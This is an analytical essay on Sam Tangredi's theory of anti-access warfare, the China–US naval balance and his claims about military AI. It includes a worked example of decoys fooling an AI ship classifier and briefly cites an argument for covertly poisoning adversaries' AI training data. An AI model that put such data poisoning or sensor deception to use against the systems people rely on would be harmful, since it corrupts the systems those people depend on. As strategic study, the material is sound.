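# Sam J. Tangredi on US–China Competition in Military AI and Naval Power

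## Tangredi's theory of anti-access warfare and its application to China

Sam J. Tangredi is an American naval strategist and retired navy captain. He writes about how a weaker power can keep a stronger one out of a region, about the size of fleets, and about artificial intelligence in war. He graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1978, earned a doctorate in international relations in 1989, held command at sea and directed several strategic planning offices. In 2016 he joined the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where he became director of the Institute for Future Warfare Studies in 2017 and took the Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies in 2019. His faculty page, the U.S. Naval War College's *Sam J. Tangredi, Ph.D*, now lists him in its Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute. The autumn issue of the college's journal, the Naval War College Review (2026), lists him as editor in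 chief. His books include *Anti-Access Warfare: Countering A2/AD Strategies* (2013) and *AI at War* (2021), which he edited with George Galdorisi.

Anti-access means keeping an enemy's forces out of a theatre of war, while area denial means limiting what they can do once inside. American officers usually combine the two as A2/AD, and many weapons serve both purposes. Analysts writing in English prefer the term "counter-intervention" for China's version. *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities and the Role of Indo-Pacific Allies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress, uses the term for the ways China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would deter or defeat a foreign military that tried to join a conflict near China.

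The PLA uses the term "intelligentization" for building AI into its weapons, command and planning. The most immediate use of AI for anti-access is sorting data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that the PLA wants AI to speed up its processing of images and intercepted signals, and that Chinese researchers have studied how AI might help naval radars resist American jamming.

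Taiwan lies off the Chinese coast in the Western Pacific, in the middle of what planners call the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Philippines and Borneo. A second chain, up to 3,000 kilometres out, links Japan, Guam and Papua New Guinea. The United States keeps some forces in Japan and on Guam, but most would have to cross the ocean. A strategy discussed at the naval forum CIMSEC assumes China might try to seize its objective quickly. If it succeeded, American forces outside the area would have to fight their way in to reverse the result.

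### The five elements

Tangredi thinks anti-access warfare is ancient, though much commentary treats it as a product of the precision missile. According to the publisher's description in Better Read's *Anti-Access Warfare*, his book treats it as a routine part of grand strategy for weaker powers throughout history and finds that it has largely failed when the stronger side was a maritime power. He therefore defends reliance on navies, which others had begun to think too vulnerable.

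Tangredi (2018), in *Antiaccess Warfare as Strategy*, reduces the theory to five elements. The first is the defender's belief that its opponent is strategically superior, judged by military, political, diplomatic and economic power worldwide. This belief is the motive for choosing anti-access. The defender may also be an aggressor, since a state may seize a neighbour's territory and then use anti-access to keep the stronger power from taking it back.

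Tangredi next turns to "the primacy of geography". Distance delays the attacker, and straits and islands channel its ships into places where the defender can wear them down. Tangredi observes that anyone who uses the phrase "first island chain" already accepts the primacy of geography in China's case. He derives the general predominance of the maritime domain from geography, and includes the air and space above the sea in that domain. He calls objections to this "largely parochial" because wide oceans separate the United States from every region where it might fight such a war. The argument is sound for the United States but would not apply to a war between two land powers with a common border.

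The fourth element is information and intelligence, along with deception. Tangredi is more concerned with strategic deception, which targets national leaders over long periods, than with battlefield deception, which fools a commander or, as he later argued, an AI system.

Tangredi gives most weight to what he calls extrinsic events, which happen outside the contested region or do not involve military force, but have "a significant impact on the strategically superior power's decision making". He finds that historically, defenders who adopt anti-access rarely beat the stronger power in combat. Instead, the stronger power gives up because something else comes to matter more. Xerxes, the Persian king who invaded Greece in 480 BC, had already burned Athens when the Greek fleet cut his supply lines, but according to Tangredi he stopped because he feared revolts elsewhere in his empire. Elizabeth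 I of England paid for the Dutch war against Spain, let privateers attack Spanish colonies and entertained offers of marriage to prevent a Franco-Spanish alliance. Tangredi argues that over two decades this effectively bankrupted Spain and left it unable to concentrate enough force to land in England.

It is hard to say how much of the Persian withdrawal to credit to revolts, because the Greeks also won at Salamis and then at Plataea, where they destroyed the army Xerxes had left behind. The definition is also a problem. It counts an event as extrinsic only if it influenced the stronger side's leaders, so anyone who searches past wars for extrinsic events will necessarily find influential ones. A fair test would need a list of distractions that arose and made no difference, including Tangredi's own Japanese case.

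### Imperial Japan

Japan's leaders wanted conquests in Asia and the Pacific. The competent ones, such as Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, knew that the United States was stronger by almost any measure. They planned to drive American forces out of the western Pacific and then keep them out with a barrier of fortified islands backed by a powerful navy.

Yoshihara describes in *Anti-Access in Comparative Perspective* how the barrier was supposed to work. The American fleet would have to cross the Pacific on lengthening supply lines, while the Japanese fought close to their own bases. Japanese submarines would wait for the fleet in picket lines, bombers would attack it from the Marianas, the Carolines and the Marshalls, and cruisers and destroyers would strike at night with the Type 93, a long-range torpedo that left almost no wake. Japanese planners expected these attacks to reduce the American fleet's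 fighting power by as much as a third. Their main battle fleet, held back until then, would defeat what remained.

Parts of the plan worked, but they did not stop the American advance. Bombers flying from Indochina sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* in the South China Sea, and Japanese night attacks inflicted heavy losses on American squadrons around Guadalcanal in 1942 and 1943. At Okinawa, near the end of the war, suicide aircraft sank or badly damaged more than 120 ships in two months.

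Japan also had its extrinsic event. Tangredi holds that its 1940 alliance with Germany "can be understood only as" an effort to help draw the United States into a European war and so divert it from the Pacific. "Only" is too strong, because the treaty promised mutual aid if a power not yet at war attacked one of the signatories, and historians commonly read it as an attempt to deter the United States from fighting at all. If Tangredi is right about the motive, Japan got what it wanted when the United States went to war with Germany and gave Europe priority. The United States still broke through the island barrier.

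The most likely reason is Pearl Harbor, which gave Americans a stake in the Pacific war that they would not give up for anything elsewhere. Persia and Spain had less at stake in Greece and England than in their own empires. If that is the difference, an extrinsic event draws the stronger power away only when it cares more about that event than about the contested region. Applied to China, the theory then depends on how much the United States values Taiwan, or a reef.

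### The case against campaign analysis

Campaign analysis models a military operation, such as how many missiles would be fired at how many ships over how many days. Tangredi objects that analysts treat it as the whole subject, though he does not want the Pentagon to stop using it. An anti-access strategy, as he understands it, includes political, diplomatic, economic, legal, social and media action, and it begins in peacetime, before there is a campaign to model. The Defense Department controls few of the means of countering such action, and the departments that do control them seldom see access as their responsibility.

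He blames the acronym for some of this. Analysts use "A2/AD" mostly as an adjective for weapons, which draws discussion towards questions like whether a DF-21 missile can hit an aircraft carrier. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, discouraged the term in 2016 for a different reason. He disliked maps on which red arcs marked the range of Chinese missiles as though no ship could survive inside them. Tangredi agrees with Richardson that the military understands the operational problem, but argues that no one in government has properly examined the strategic one.

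Tangredi wants the Commerce Department to find out whether American industry depends on Chinese rare earths, the metals used in high-technology manufacturing, and whether to stockpile them. He thinks the Treasury should study the effects of a sudden withdrawal of Chinese investment, and whether the United States could cancel Chinese-held treasury bills without wrecking the rest of the bond market. The State Department should consider a treaty limiting intermediate-range missiles in Asia. He also wants an estimate of what would happen to world markets if the navy stopped oil shipments from the Persian Gulf to China.

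To coordinate this, Tangredi proposes adding a special assistant to the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, to manage the drafting of an "access strategy". He thinks this would be a better first step than publishing a presidential strategy, which other agencies would probably not read, or appointing a policy "czar", whose influence would last only as long as the president's attention. He admits that the assistant might also be ignored and that the council might start to see conspiracies everywhere.

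The complaint about scope is fair, since a model that starts when the first missile is fired cannot account for an embargo announced a month earlier. But Tangredi also claims that questions about competing interests, "not a weapons count, will determine the outcome of an antiaccess conflict". That does not follow, because how much a president would give up to avoid a fight depends partly on how many ships would be lost, and planners estimate that number with campaign analysis. Tangredi offers good questions and a person to ask them, but no way to judge how likely any extrinsic event is or how much it would matter.

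### China in the theory

Tangredi applies the theory to a crisis over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China has built fortified bases on reefs that its neighbours also claim. He concedes in a note that a war over Taiwan is more likely and would strain American forces more.

Tangredi suggests that China might not need to fire a missile or send its fleet to sea in a crisis over the Spratly Islands, which most analysts would treat as a fight between Chinese missiles and American ships. China's DF-21 missile was designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and an observer can hardly tell a nuclear-armed one from a conventional one. China might announce that it did not rule out using tactical nuclear weapons to defend its claims. An American president would then have to threaten a nuclear response, back away, say something ambiguous or ignore the threat, in a dispute over reefs. China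 might also stop exporting rare earths to anyone who challenged it, or threaten to withdraw its investments abroad. Few countries would join a coalition against China under these threats.

Some of Tangredi's analysis is now out of date. He assumed that the United States could not match China's land-based missiles because a 1987 treaty with Moscow forbade them. The United States left that treaty in 2019. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in April 2024 the US Army deployed its Typhon launcher, which can fire at targets up to about 2,800 kilometres away, to the northern Philippines. Tangredi also thought American commitments around the South China Sea were too loose to bind Washington. But the Philippines is a treaty ally, and guidelines issued in 2023 made explicit that the treaty covers attacks anywhere in that sea on Philippine forces, public vessels and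 aircraft, including those of the coast guard. The nuclear threat always looked remote, and Olli Suorsa's *Attaining All-Domain Control* (Pacific Forum, 2025), which examines the same theatre, calls the use of weapons of mass destruction there possible but unlikely.

The economic part of Tangredi's argument has held up better. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths, though it did so in response to American tariffs rather than to support a territorial claim.

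Chinese sources also support the idea that China sees itself as the weaker side. In 2014, Xi Jinping told the PLA to prepare for military intervention by "a powerful enemy", a phrase PLA writers often use for the United States, and the 2020 edition of a PLA strategy textbook repeatedly mentions this danger. But the military balance behind that perception has shifted. China's navy has had more ships than the American navy since about 2017, though the American fleet still has greater total tonnage.

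It is less certain whether China has an anti-access strategy in Tangredi's broad sense. He holds that potential opponents rely on the concept whatever they call it. The Commission more cautiously describes counter-intervention as a component of PLA operational practice that "does not itself constitute a Chinese strategy". Tangredi expects some analysts to doubt that any government could coordinate missiles, trade and diplomacy toward one goal. He answers that authoritarian regimes can, citing imperial Japan and the Argentine junta of the 1982 Falklands War, both of which lost their wars.

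He returned to the subject in 2019 with "Anti-Access Strategies in the Pacific: The United States and China", published in the US Army War College's journal Parameters. The editor paired it with an article on Russian forces under the heading "A2/AD Myths".

### How far China can reach

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, and Ivan Oelrich, a weapons analyst, make the sharpest military argument about the limits of Chinese anti-access in a 2016 policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, using the kind of analysis Tangredi thinks insufficient. They reason that a defender must find and track a distant moving ship before hitting it. Radar satellites can do this, but an enemy can destroy them, and in a long competition will. The defender must then rely on radar aircraft, which survive only under the protection of ground-based missile batteries. They conclude that China's reach is strongest over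 land it controls and weakens with distance from that land.

On this view, neither side ends up commanding the Western Pacific. China dominates the air and sea around its mainland, the United States does so around its allies, and much of the South and East China Seas becomes a zone where neither can move freely on the surface or in the air. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines lie mostly or entirely beyond Chinese control, but Taiwan lies well inside it. Biddle and Oelrich concluded that the United States could do without AirSea Battle, a Pentagon plan to restore access through strikes deep into mainland China that carried some risk of nuclear war.

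Chinese forces have grown a great deal since then.

| Force | Size or reach | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range ballistic missiles (about 1,500 km) | 200–300 in 2015; 1,000 in 2023 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Intermediate-range ballistic missiles (3,000–4,000 km) | 16–30 in 2018; 500 in 2023 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Airborne early-warning aircraft | 52 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
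| Satellites | 92 for surveillance, 81 for intercepting signals | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Over-the-horizon radar | Ships and aircraft up to 3,000 km from the coast | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| South Sea Fleet | One carrier, 30 cruisers, destroyers and frigates, 23 submarines | Pacific Forum |

The missile figures weaken Biddle and Oelrich's argument less than they seem to, because Japan can be within range of Chinese missiles without being under Chinese control. China can now threaten bases out to the second island chain, but a missile aimed at a runway on Guam needs only the runway's coordinates. Keeping ships out of the same waters is a different task because ships move.

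China's sensors are a more serious challenge. China tripled its surveillance satellites in low orbit between 2018 and 2024. It also has satellites in geostationary orbit that can watch most of the region continuously, though at low resolution. One uses radar with a resolution of 20 metres, and an aircraft carrier is more than 300 metres long. J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, an air power research centre, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the whole network could give the PLA local dominance in key areas as far as the second island chain. Biddle and Oelrich were describing a long contest in which each side has learned to blind the other's satellites. In the first days of a war, before its satellites were blinded, China might see much further than Biddle and Oelrich suggest.

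China built seven artificial islands in the South China Sea's Spratlys between 2013 and 2018, three of them with runways three kilometres long, and put radars and missiles on them. Suorsa concludes in the Pacific Forum study that the PLA is "rapidly attaining an all-domain control" of that sea. That is a fair description of peacetime, when the radars are not under attack. In a war, small islands with fixed installations would be easy to find, and Biddle and Oelrich's forecast of a contested zone may still hold.

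Weapons counts also do not measure competence. The PLA still trails the United States in finding submarines, a major weakness in a barrier meant to stop a navy with very good submarines. It has no recent combat experience, its repair crews might struggle to keep new equipment working under fire, and corruption charges in 2023 raised doubts about the readiness of the Rocket Force, which operates the missiles.

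The two approaches converge on Taiwan. Biddle and Oelrich think that missiles and sensors like China's own would let Taiwan inflict prohibitive losses on an invasion force, but that American forces probably could not keep Taiwan's sea trade open. The outcome would then depend on a distant American blockade of China, and on which economy could better withstand the loss of trade. Their campaign analysis therefore leads to an economic question for the Treasury and Commerce Departments, which is where Tangredi wanted to begin. Allied politics matter at least as much. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns that Japan, the Philippines and Australia are cooperating more closely with Washington but have not necessarily committed to letting American forces use their bases in a war. If Japan refused, those forces would have to operate farther from Taiwan than most of the missiles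 in the table could push them.

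## Why Tangredi expects China to lead in military AI

Tangredi thinks the United States should not count on better AI to make up the difference if China can keep American forces at a distance and put more ships to sea. In *Bigger Fleets Win*, Tangredi (2023) predicted that China would be "the inherent leader in military applications of AI". The article appeared in January 2023 in Proceedings, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, and is mostly about how many ships a navy needs. He discusses AI when answering the suggestion that a navy of five ships could beat one of 500 by shutting down its information systems. He replies that no such five-ship navy exists, and that the enemy to worry about would have 500 ships at least as advanced as the five.

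Tangredi writes that there are "several reasons" for his prediction but lists none. In a note, he refers readers to "AI Programs of Potential Military Opponents", his chapter in *AI at War*, a book he co-edited. The chapter is not freely available, and reviewers of the book have not described its argument. Hoffman's (2022) review in Joint Force Quarterly singled out three chapters by other contributors. A 2021 review in The Naval Review mentions that China is building AI into its forces and investing in ways to defeat other countries' AI. A review in the Journal of Cyber Policy mentions that China most likely uses AI to monitor the political loyalty of junior officers. Neither reviewer named the contributor who made these points. This section therefore relies on Tangredi's other writing, where his reasons may differ from those in the chapter.

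### The reasons he has given elsewhere

In his prize-winning essay "Sun Tzu Versus AI", published in Proceedings in May 2021, Tangredi argued that AI is only as good as the information it receives, so investing in sensors matters more than investing in algorithms. He credited the Chinese Communist Party with understanding this. The party was building a surveillance network with at least one state camera for every ten people, or at least 140 million in a country of 1.4 billion.

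The cameras are good evidence that the Party takes data collection seriously, but weak evidence about war at sea, because street cameras don't record American destroyers. Tangredi did not claim that domestic surveillance would supply the data a naval AI system needs.

In the same essay, he called China and Russia "U.S. peers in AI systems development" and described both as able to control their commercial developers. That puts China level with the United States rather than ahead, and including Russia suggests that his standard for a peer was fairly low. Control over companies could explain how China might pull ahead, since the Party can order a company to work for the military, while the Pentagon has to offer it a contract. Tangredi did not develop this point in 2021.

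He also warned about sabotage, calling the two countries' ability to insert malware into American commercial AI "prodigious". He thought the danger extended to military systems built from commercial products, but gave no example. If he is right, China could gain on the United States by making American systems worse, without improving its own. But American intelligence agencies could presumably try the same against Chinese companies.

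Tangredi emphasizes money more in his writing with his co-editor. In the June 2021 paper *Algorithms of Armageddon*, Galdorisi and Tangredi wrote that China and Russia were "investing hundreds of billions in AI", much of it to gain a military advantage over the United States. "China is voting with yuan," they added. They cited no source for the figure, which covers two countries, has no time period and mixes civilian with military spending, so it cannot show that China was outspending the United States on military AI.

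Galdorisi and Tangredi had better evidence of Chinese intentions. They quoted the 2017 AI plan from China's cabinet, the State Council. The plan called for AI technology to pass in both directions between civilian and military use, and for AI to support command decisions and defence equipment. Its first step was to keep up with the most advanced countries, which is a modest goal if China is an inherent leader. They also asserted in a note, citing a 2017 navy advisory report, that potential adversaries were often putting AI into their weapons faster than the American military was.

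In 2024 the two men used the same title for a book, in which they argued that if current trends continued, the leader in military AI "will not be the United States". Gerstell quotes that sentence in *Preparing Today for Tomorrow's AI Wars*. O'Flaherty (2025) quotes a blunter one in *Algorithms of Armageddon*, a review for British naval readers, that the United States "is losing the AI arms race".

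Batch's *Book Review*, written for the Australian Army's research centre, gives the fullest account of Galdorisi and Tangredi's reasons. According to Batch, they argue that the Chinese state forces companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to hand over their AI technology, and so can combine commercial work with its own surveillance and weapons programmes. American law and procurement rules keep commercial and military AI further apart. American companies have also sold AI technology to China, which reverse-engineered it for military use, while American start-ups with useful ideas could not meet the Pentagon's requirements for contractors. O'Flaherty reports a further reason, that rivals develop AI faster because they worry less about legal detail and moral agreement.

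These are the most substantial reasons Tangredi has offered, though he shares them with Galdorisi. They concern how the two countries are governed, which might explain why the 2023 article uses the word "inherent". But the book's prediction is conditional. Galdorisi and Tangredi wanted the United States to change course, and if it could stay ahead by reforming its procurement, China's lead would not be inherent.

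Some of the American weaknesses they described have also eased. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thought their picture of a Silicon Valley reluctant to work on defence was already somewhat dated. Private investors were backing defence start-ups, and the large companies had become more willing after Russia invaded Ukraine. Relations between the technology industry and the military are still awkward. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, although Anthropic's terms forbid using the model for violent purposes. Claude's role in the operation is unconfirmed.

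### What kind of lead he needs

Tangredi's prediction is about military applications, so it will be correct only if China leads in both the AI systems its forces have in service and their skill in using them. A country could lead in AI research but have few AI systems in its armed forces, or have many and use them poorly. A lead in research would help, but a military can also buy, copy or steal what others have invented, as Galdorisi and Tangredi assume when they complain about reverse engineering.

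Spending, cameras and control over companies mostly affect research and the supply of technology. They are weak evidence of whether a Chinese submarine hunter has a useful AI system on board, or whether its crew knows when to distrust the system.

Tangredi can argue that the United States cannot rely on AI to offset a larger Chinese navy without predicting that China will lead. China only has to be close enough to prevent a lasting American advantage. Parity, which he claimed in 2021, would be sufficient.

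### What Chinese specialists think

Chinese defence writers have been less confident about China's position than Tangredi has. For the 2024 study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare to identify what the writers saw as the PLA's obstacles. They described technological problems that could keep China from getting the benefits its leaders expect.

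The order of Chinese military reform makes such problems likely. CSET describes three overlapping phases: mechanization, "informatization" (using information technology for command, precision strikes and operations in space and cyberspace), and intelligentization. In 2017 Xi Jinping was still asking the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, while also telling it to speed up work on AI. An AI system can't combine reports from ships, aircraft and satellites unless networks already connect them.

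*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a larger survey based on 140 Chinese articles, offers similar evidence. It opens with a writer from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, who argued that China "urgently needs to catch up". As evidence, the writer cited the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's 2014 plan to use AI and unmanned systems to stay ahead of its rivals. Galdorisi and Tangredi had discussed the same strategy as a response to declining American advantages.

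Alarm on both sides warrants scepticism, because a Chinese defence company gains if people believe China is behind, much as American advocates of military AI gain if people believe the United States is. Still, the articles in Bresnick's study are somewhat credible because they discuss particular obstacles, which an appeal for money does not require.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed articles in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, and argued that the PLA may expect too much of AI. Koichiro Takagi is a colonel in Japan's army who heads a defence policy section on its joint staff. Bresnick's authors doubted whether China could build the systems it wanted, while Takagi worries that the systems might disappoint even if China built them. A military that overrates its AI could look like a leader because it spends heavily and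 fields a great deal of it, without fighting any better.

PLA Daily is a limited guide to what officers believe. A writer for War on the Rocks points out that it is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and prints nothing without institutional approval. Takagi's evidence therefore shows the hopes the PLA has been willing to endorse in public, though its planners may privately be more sceptical.

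In a March 2026 study of PLA views on AI, the American research organisation RAND (2026) identifies integration as the key to intelligentization. This weakens the argument from Party control. The Party can make Alibaba hand over an algorithm, but the PLA still has to connect it to its own radars, communications and staff procedures, and a company's cooperation does not ensure that the PLA will do this well.

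### What is in service

By 2026, reporting suggested that the United States was ahead. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, for the view that American forces have a "commanding" lead over China in AI. The institute is part of the US military, and much of what the PLA does is secret, but the institute's judgement fits what is known of American practice. The Pentagon has adopted an "AI-first" approach that, according to Perry World House, covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning every step up to the strike. Some of this is still aspiration, but the Maduro operation is evidence that American forces have already used AI.

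Much of the public evidence about China concerns what the PLA wants or is trying out. Its procurement documents include requests for software to make deepfakes, convincing false images, video and audio that could mislead an enemy's commanders or public. It is also looking for algorithms to help target satellites. Its officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields in training. A procurement request shows what a military thinks it lacks, so a long list of requests is poor evidence of a lead.

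The Chinese navy's most relevant work is under water, where it is experimenting with a range of autonomous vehicles. China has also placed advanced sensors in the oceans. Bresnick told Military Times that the PLA's priorities include making such vehicles more autonomous, gathering large volumes of data and adding AI to its computer networks. Vehicles that could distinguish a submarine's sound from ocean noise without contacting their operators would help the PLA find submarines, which is one of its weaknesses. Even without leading the world in AI, China could benefit from this by making the waters around Taiwan more dangerous for American submarines.

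Hu (2026), in *AI and the future of sea power*, argued in a magazine run by China's state shipbuilder that AI is beginning to change sea power fundamentally, and that adapting organisations is as important as inventing technology. Hu Bo directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University and has led the development of a data service for tracking activity at sea, offered through a company. Galdorisi and Tangredi expect the Party to exploit this kind of civilian work, though Hu's involvement does not show that the navy uses the service.

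Outsiders cannot see the PLA's progress in using AI for command. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens suggests that analysts could estimate how far the PLA is likely to get by watching whether Chinese civilians begin to use AI successfully for related kinds of decisions. This method depends on technology moving easily from companies to the military. If integration is as hard as RAND's emphasis on it implies, civilian success would make the PLA look further ahead than it is.

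### Skill in using it

Tangredi's prediction is weakest on skill. Bresnick told Military Times that PLA leaders value AI for making decisions partly because most of their personnel have no battlefield experience. That gives China a strong motive to adopt AI, but it also leaves Chinese officers with less experience to draw on when an AI recommendation looks wrong.

The Party's control, which Galdorisi and Tangredi count as an advantage, also causes problems for China's military AI. Bresnick said that Chinese officials fear AI might use or produce information that contradicts Xi and Party ideology. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that subordinates already shape intelligence to suit their leaders, which could give Beijing a false sense of its readiness for war. An article in The Runway, an Australian air force publication, argues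 that Xi's purges have removed experienced commanders, that the PLA is relying on AI to make up for the loss, and that political pressure is distorting the data the AI depends on. If officers embellished exercise reports for their superiors, an AI system trained on those reports would overestimate the PLA's performance.

Command may also be slow. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that its use of AI was "spotty" and that its dual command structure could hold up quick decisions, since political commissars rank equally with commanders. Chinese warships also carry commissars, and an incoming missile leaves little time for two people to agree. This would matter less for automatic defences, which a ship's officers can authorise in advance, than for a decision to attack.

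The PLA has shown some awareness of these risks. The navy's newspaper, People's Navy, published *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024, translated by the US Naval War College) in a series meant to teach sailors about AI in war. According to War on the Rocks, PLA Daily has repeatedly argued that only a human commander can bear the responsibilities of war. This is in tension with the concern Galdorisi and Tangredi expressed in 2021 that authoritarian rivals might be less committed to keeping a human in control, although they thought this applied especially to Russia.

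American forces have more practice, but almost all of it has been against weaker opponents. Venezuela could not jam, hack or mislead American systems on the scale China could, so success there is weak evidence of how the same systems would perform in the Western Pacific.

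## Why Tangredi thinks deception limits military AI

Tangredi thinks easy wars have taught American forces to trust their information too much. He made this case in his sole-authored 2021 paper "Sun Tzu Versus AI", arguing that a capable enemy would make sure much of an AI system's data was false.

### From shopping to war

Tangredi starts with the commercial AI that the Pentagon hoped to adapt. A company that recommends products assumes its customers aren't trying to fool it, and a manufacturer assumes its suppliers are honest about their parts. He invites readers to go to a shopping site and click on tennis racquets, balls and clothes they don't intend to buy. The site's software, and that of any company that buys its data, will soon classify them as tennis players. Correcting the mistake would take a sensor to detect whether they ever stepped onto a court.

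Tangredi quotes the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, "all war is based on deception", and treats deception as a permanent part of war. He prefers to call great power conflict "great systems conflict", in which each side can deceive the other on a large scale. If the two sides were about equal in other respects, he expects the advantage to go to the one with "the most accurate, meaningful, and deception-free data", since a better algorithm would only process false data faster.

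During the Cold War, Tangredi writes, American and Soviet forces were almost equally good at hiding and finding. From the 1991 Gulf War onwards, the United States fought Iraq, Serbia, the Taliban and Libya, which in his view could not deceive its sensor network. This is a little overstated, since Serbian troops in Kosovo drew NATO bombs onto dummy tanks in 1999, but the dummies did not change the outcome. American forces came to expect plentiful and mostly accurate information, and some officers suggested that they had lifted the fog of war.

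The claim about commercial AI is too sweeping. Banks use AI to detect fraud and email companies use it to filter spam, and both expect people to lie. But spammers send so many messages that filter designers always have fresh examples, while a navy might not see an enemy's best decoys until war had started. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, makes Tangredi's point more broadly, arguing that successful commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that war may lack.

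Tangredi's remedy is to spend at least as much on sensors as on AI. This is in tension with his criticism of the military for assuming after 1991 that more sensors would eliminate deception. Jones's Lemma, named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, may reconcile the two. According to Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, the rule is that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but more believable as the deceiver controls more of those channels. A second camera beside the first would therefore add little, but a sensor that measured heat or sound would force the enemy to build a more elaborate decoy.

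### Three questions for buyers

Tangredi wants the Pentagon to answer three questions before it invests in any AI system:

1. Will the data it depends on be available in a contested environment?
2. Will it still give reasonable help if the data are incomplete or partly inaccurate?
3. Can its designers make it anticipate and identify deception?

These problems need different solutions. A ship that has lost its satellite link may need a system that runs on board, but if the link works and the satellite has photographed a decoy, the ship needs another way to check what the image shows.

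### Finding an aircraft carrier

AI could help China's A2/AD forces attack American ships. Software can search satellite images for ships, match a radar contact with an intercepted radio signal, predict where a moving ship will be when a missile arrives, and recommend which contact to attack. But identifying ships is difficult even without decoys. In an image from China's geostationary radar satellite, a carrier and a large container ship would both be about fifteen pixels long.

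A hypothetical example illustrates Tangredi's point, though he gives none himself and the numbers here are invented. Suppose one American carrier is at sea with 20 decoys, and a Chinese AI classifier flags 95% of carriers and 50% of decoys as carriers. On average it will flag 0.95 carriers and 10 decoys, so the carrier accounts for about 9% of the expected flags. A commander who heard that the classifier was "95% accurate" and fired at everything it flagged would send most of the missiles at decoys.

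Now suppose the Chinese check each flagged contact with a second sensor, which passes 95% of carriers and 10% of decoys, and whose errors are independent of the first sensor's. On average, about 0.9 carriers and one decoy pass both checks. The carrier's share of the contacts that pass rises to about 47%, but the two checks together miss the real carrier about one time in ten.

| Hypothetical system | Carrier's share of expected flags |
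|---|---|
| Original sensor and classifier | 9% |
| Original sensor, better algorithm that flags every carrier | 9% |
| Original sensor, better algorithm that flags only 10% of decoys | 32% |
| Independent second sensor added | 47% |
| Second sensor added, but it passes half the decoys that fooled the first | 15% |

An algorithm that never missed a carrier would hardly help, which supports Tangredi. But one that rejected more decoys would help a great deal, though only if the sensor had recorded some difference between a decoy and a ship. With an independent second sensor, the Americans would need about 190 decoys to push the carrier's share back down to 9%. The second sensor would be worth much less if the same decoys fooled both, so a navy could follow Tangredi's advice by buying more of the sensors it already had and gain very little.

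The AI in this example is Chinese, while Tangredi worries mostly about American systems. Deception would help American carriers hide from Chinese missiles, but it would also hinder American forces searching for Chinese ships or mobile launchers. Ryan and Singer report that PLA Navy doctrine stresses decoys, camouflage and fake communications, and that Chinese commanders are supposed to create deception plans personally. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States should use covert action to corrupt the data on which its adversaries train their AI.

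RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already argued in *Military Deception* that AI might help hiders more than finders. They pointed out that a military can study its own forces in detail and use AI to generate fake sensor signatures of them, while its enemy has to learn from noisy, incomplete and possibly false observations. Geist and Blumenthal also doubted that adding sensors would be enough, because software that combines many reports must use approximations, which a deceiver might exploit. This is a serious objection to Tangredi's remedy, because he ranks software below sensors even though every new sensor makes the combining software more important.

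### The briefing with Galdorisi

Two months after the essay appeared, Tangredi and George Galdorisi gave a briefing that was much more enthusiastic about AI to the Patuxent Partnership, a Maryland defence association. They wrote that big data and AI "will lead the next revolution in military affairs". In May, Tangredi had called it dangerous to believe that AI is a game-changer.

Many of the briefing's examples concern people with too much information. Galdorisi and Tangredi asked whether the Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, sends its operator countless hours of video or an alert when it finds a ship. It might also flag ships outside the normal shipping channels, suggest where to search next, or check before transmitting whether an enemy could intercept its signals. Other software could give a commander the pros and cons of advancing, waiting or retreating. They quoted a history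 of the naval battles around Guadalcanal, where radar and other sources could have given commanding officers a clear picture, but the ships had no facility for combining the information.

The two positions are partly compatible. Tangredi defined the character of war as deception, so AI could transform how navies search and make decisions without changing what he called war's character. In his essay, he also supported investing in AI to manage the flood of data. The two men's 2024 book, according to O'Flaherty, treats "clean" data, meaning data that someone has audited and labelled correctly, as the fuel of AI. But clean data can still leave a system open to deception, because even a perfectly labelled library of ship photographs would not prepare a classifier for a decoy that nobody had photographed.

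At Guadalcanal, good information was processed poorly, whereas Tangredi warns in the essay about processing bad information quickly. The Triton drone could have either problem. Galdorisi and Tangredi suggested that it might compare its sightings with the Automatic Identification System, the radio signals in which ships report their own identity and position. Crews can falsify those signals. Software that accepted them unchecked would repeat the shopping site's mistake, but checking them against the drone's own radar and cameras would catch some of the false ones.

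The slides do not separate the two men's views. Galdorisi worked at the time for a naval centre that was developing unmanned systems, which may explain some of the enthusiasm, but the slides carry Tangredi's name too.

### Newer models

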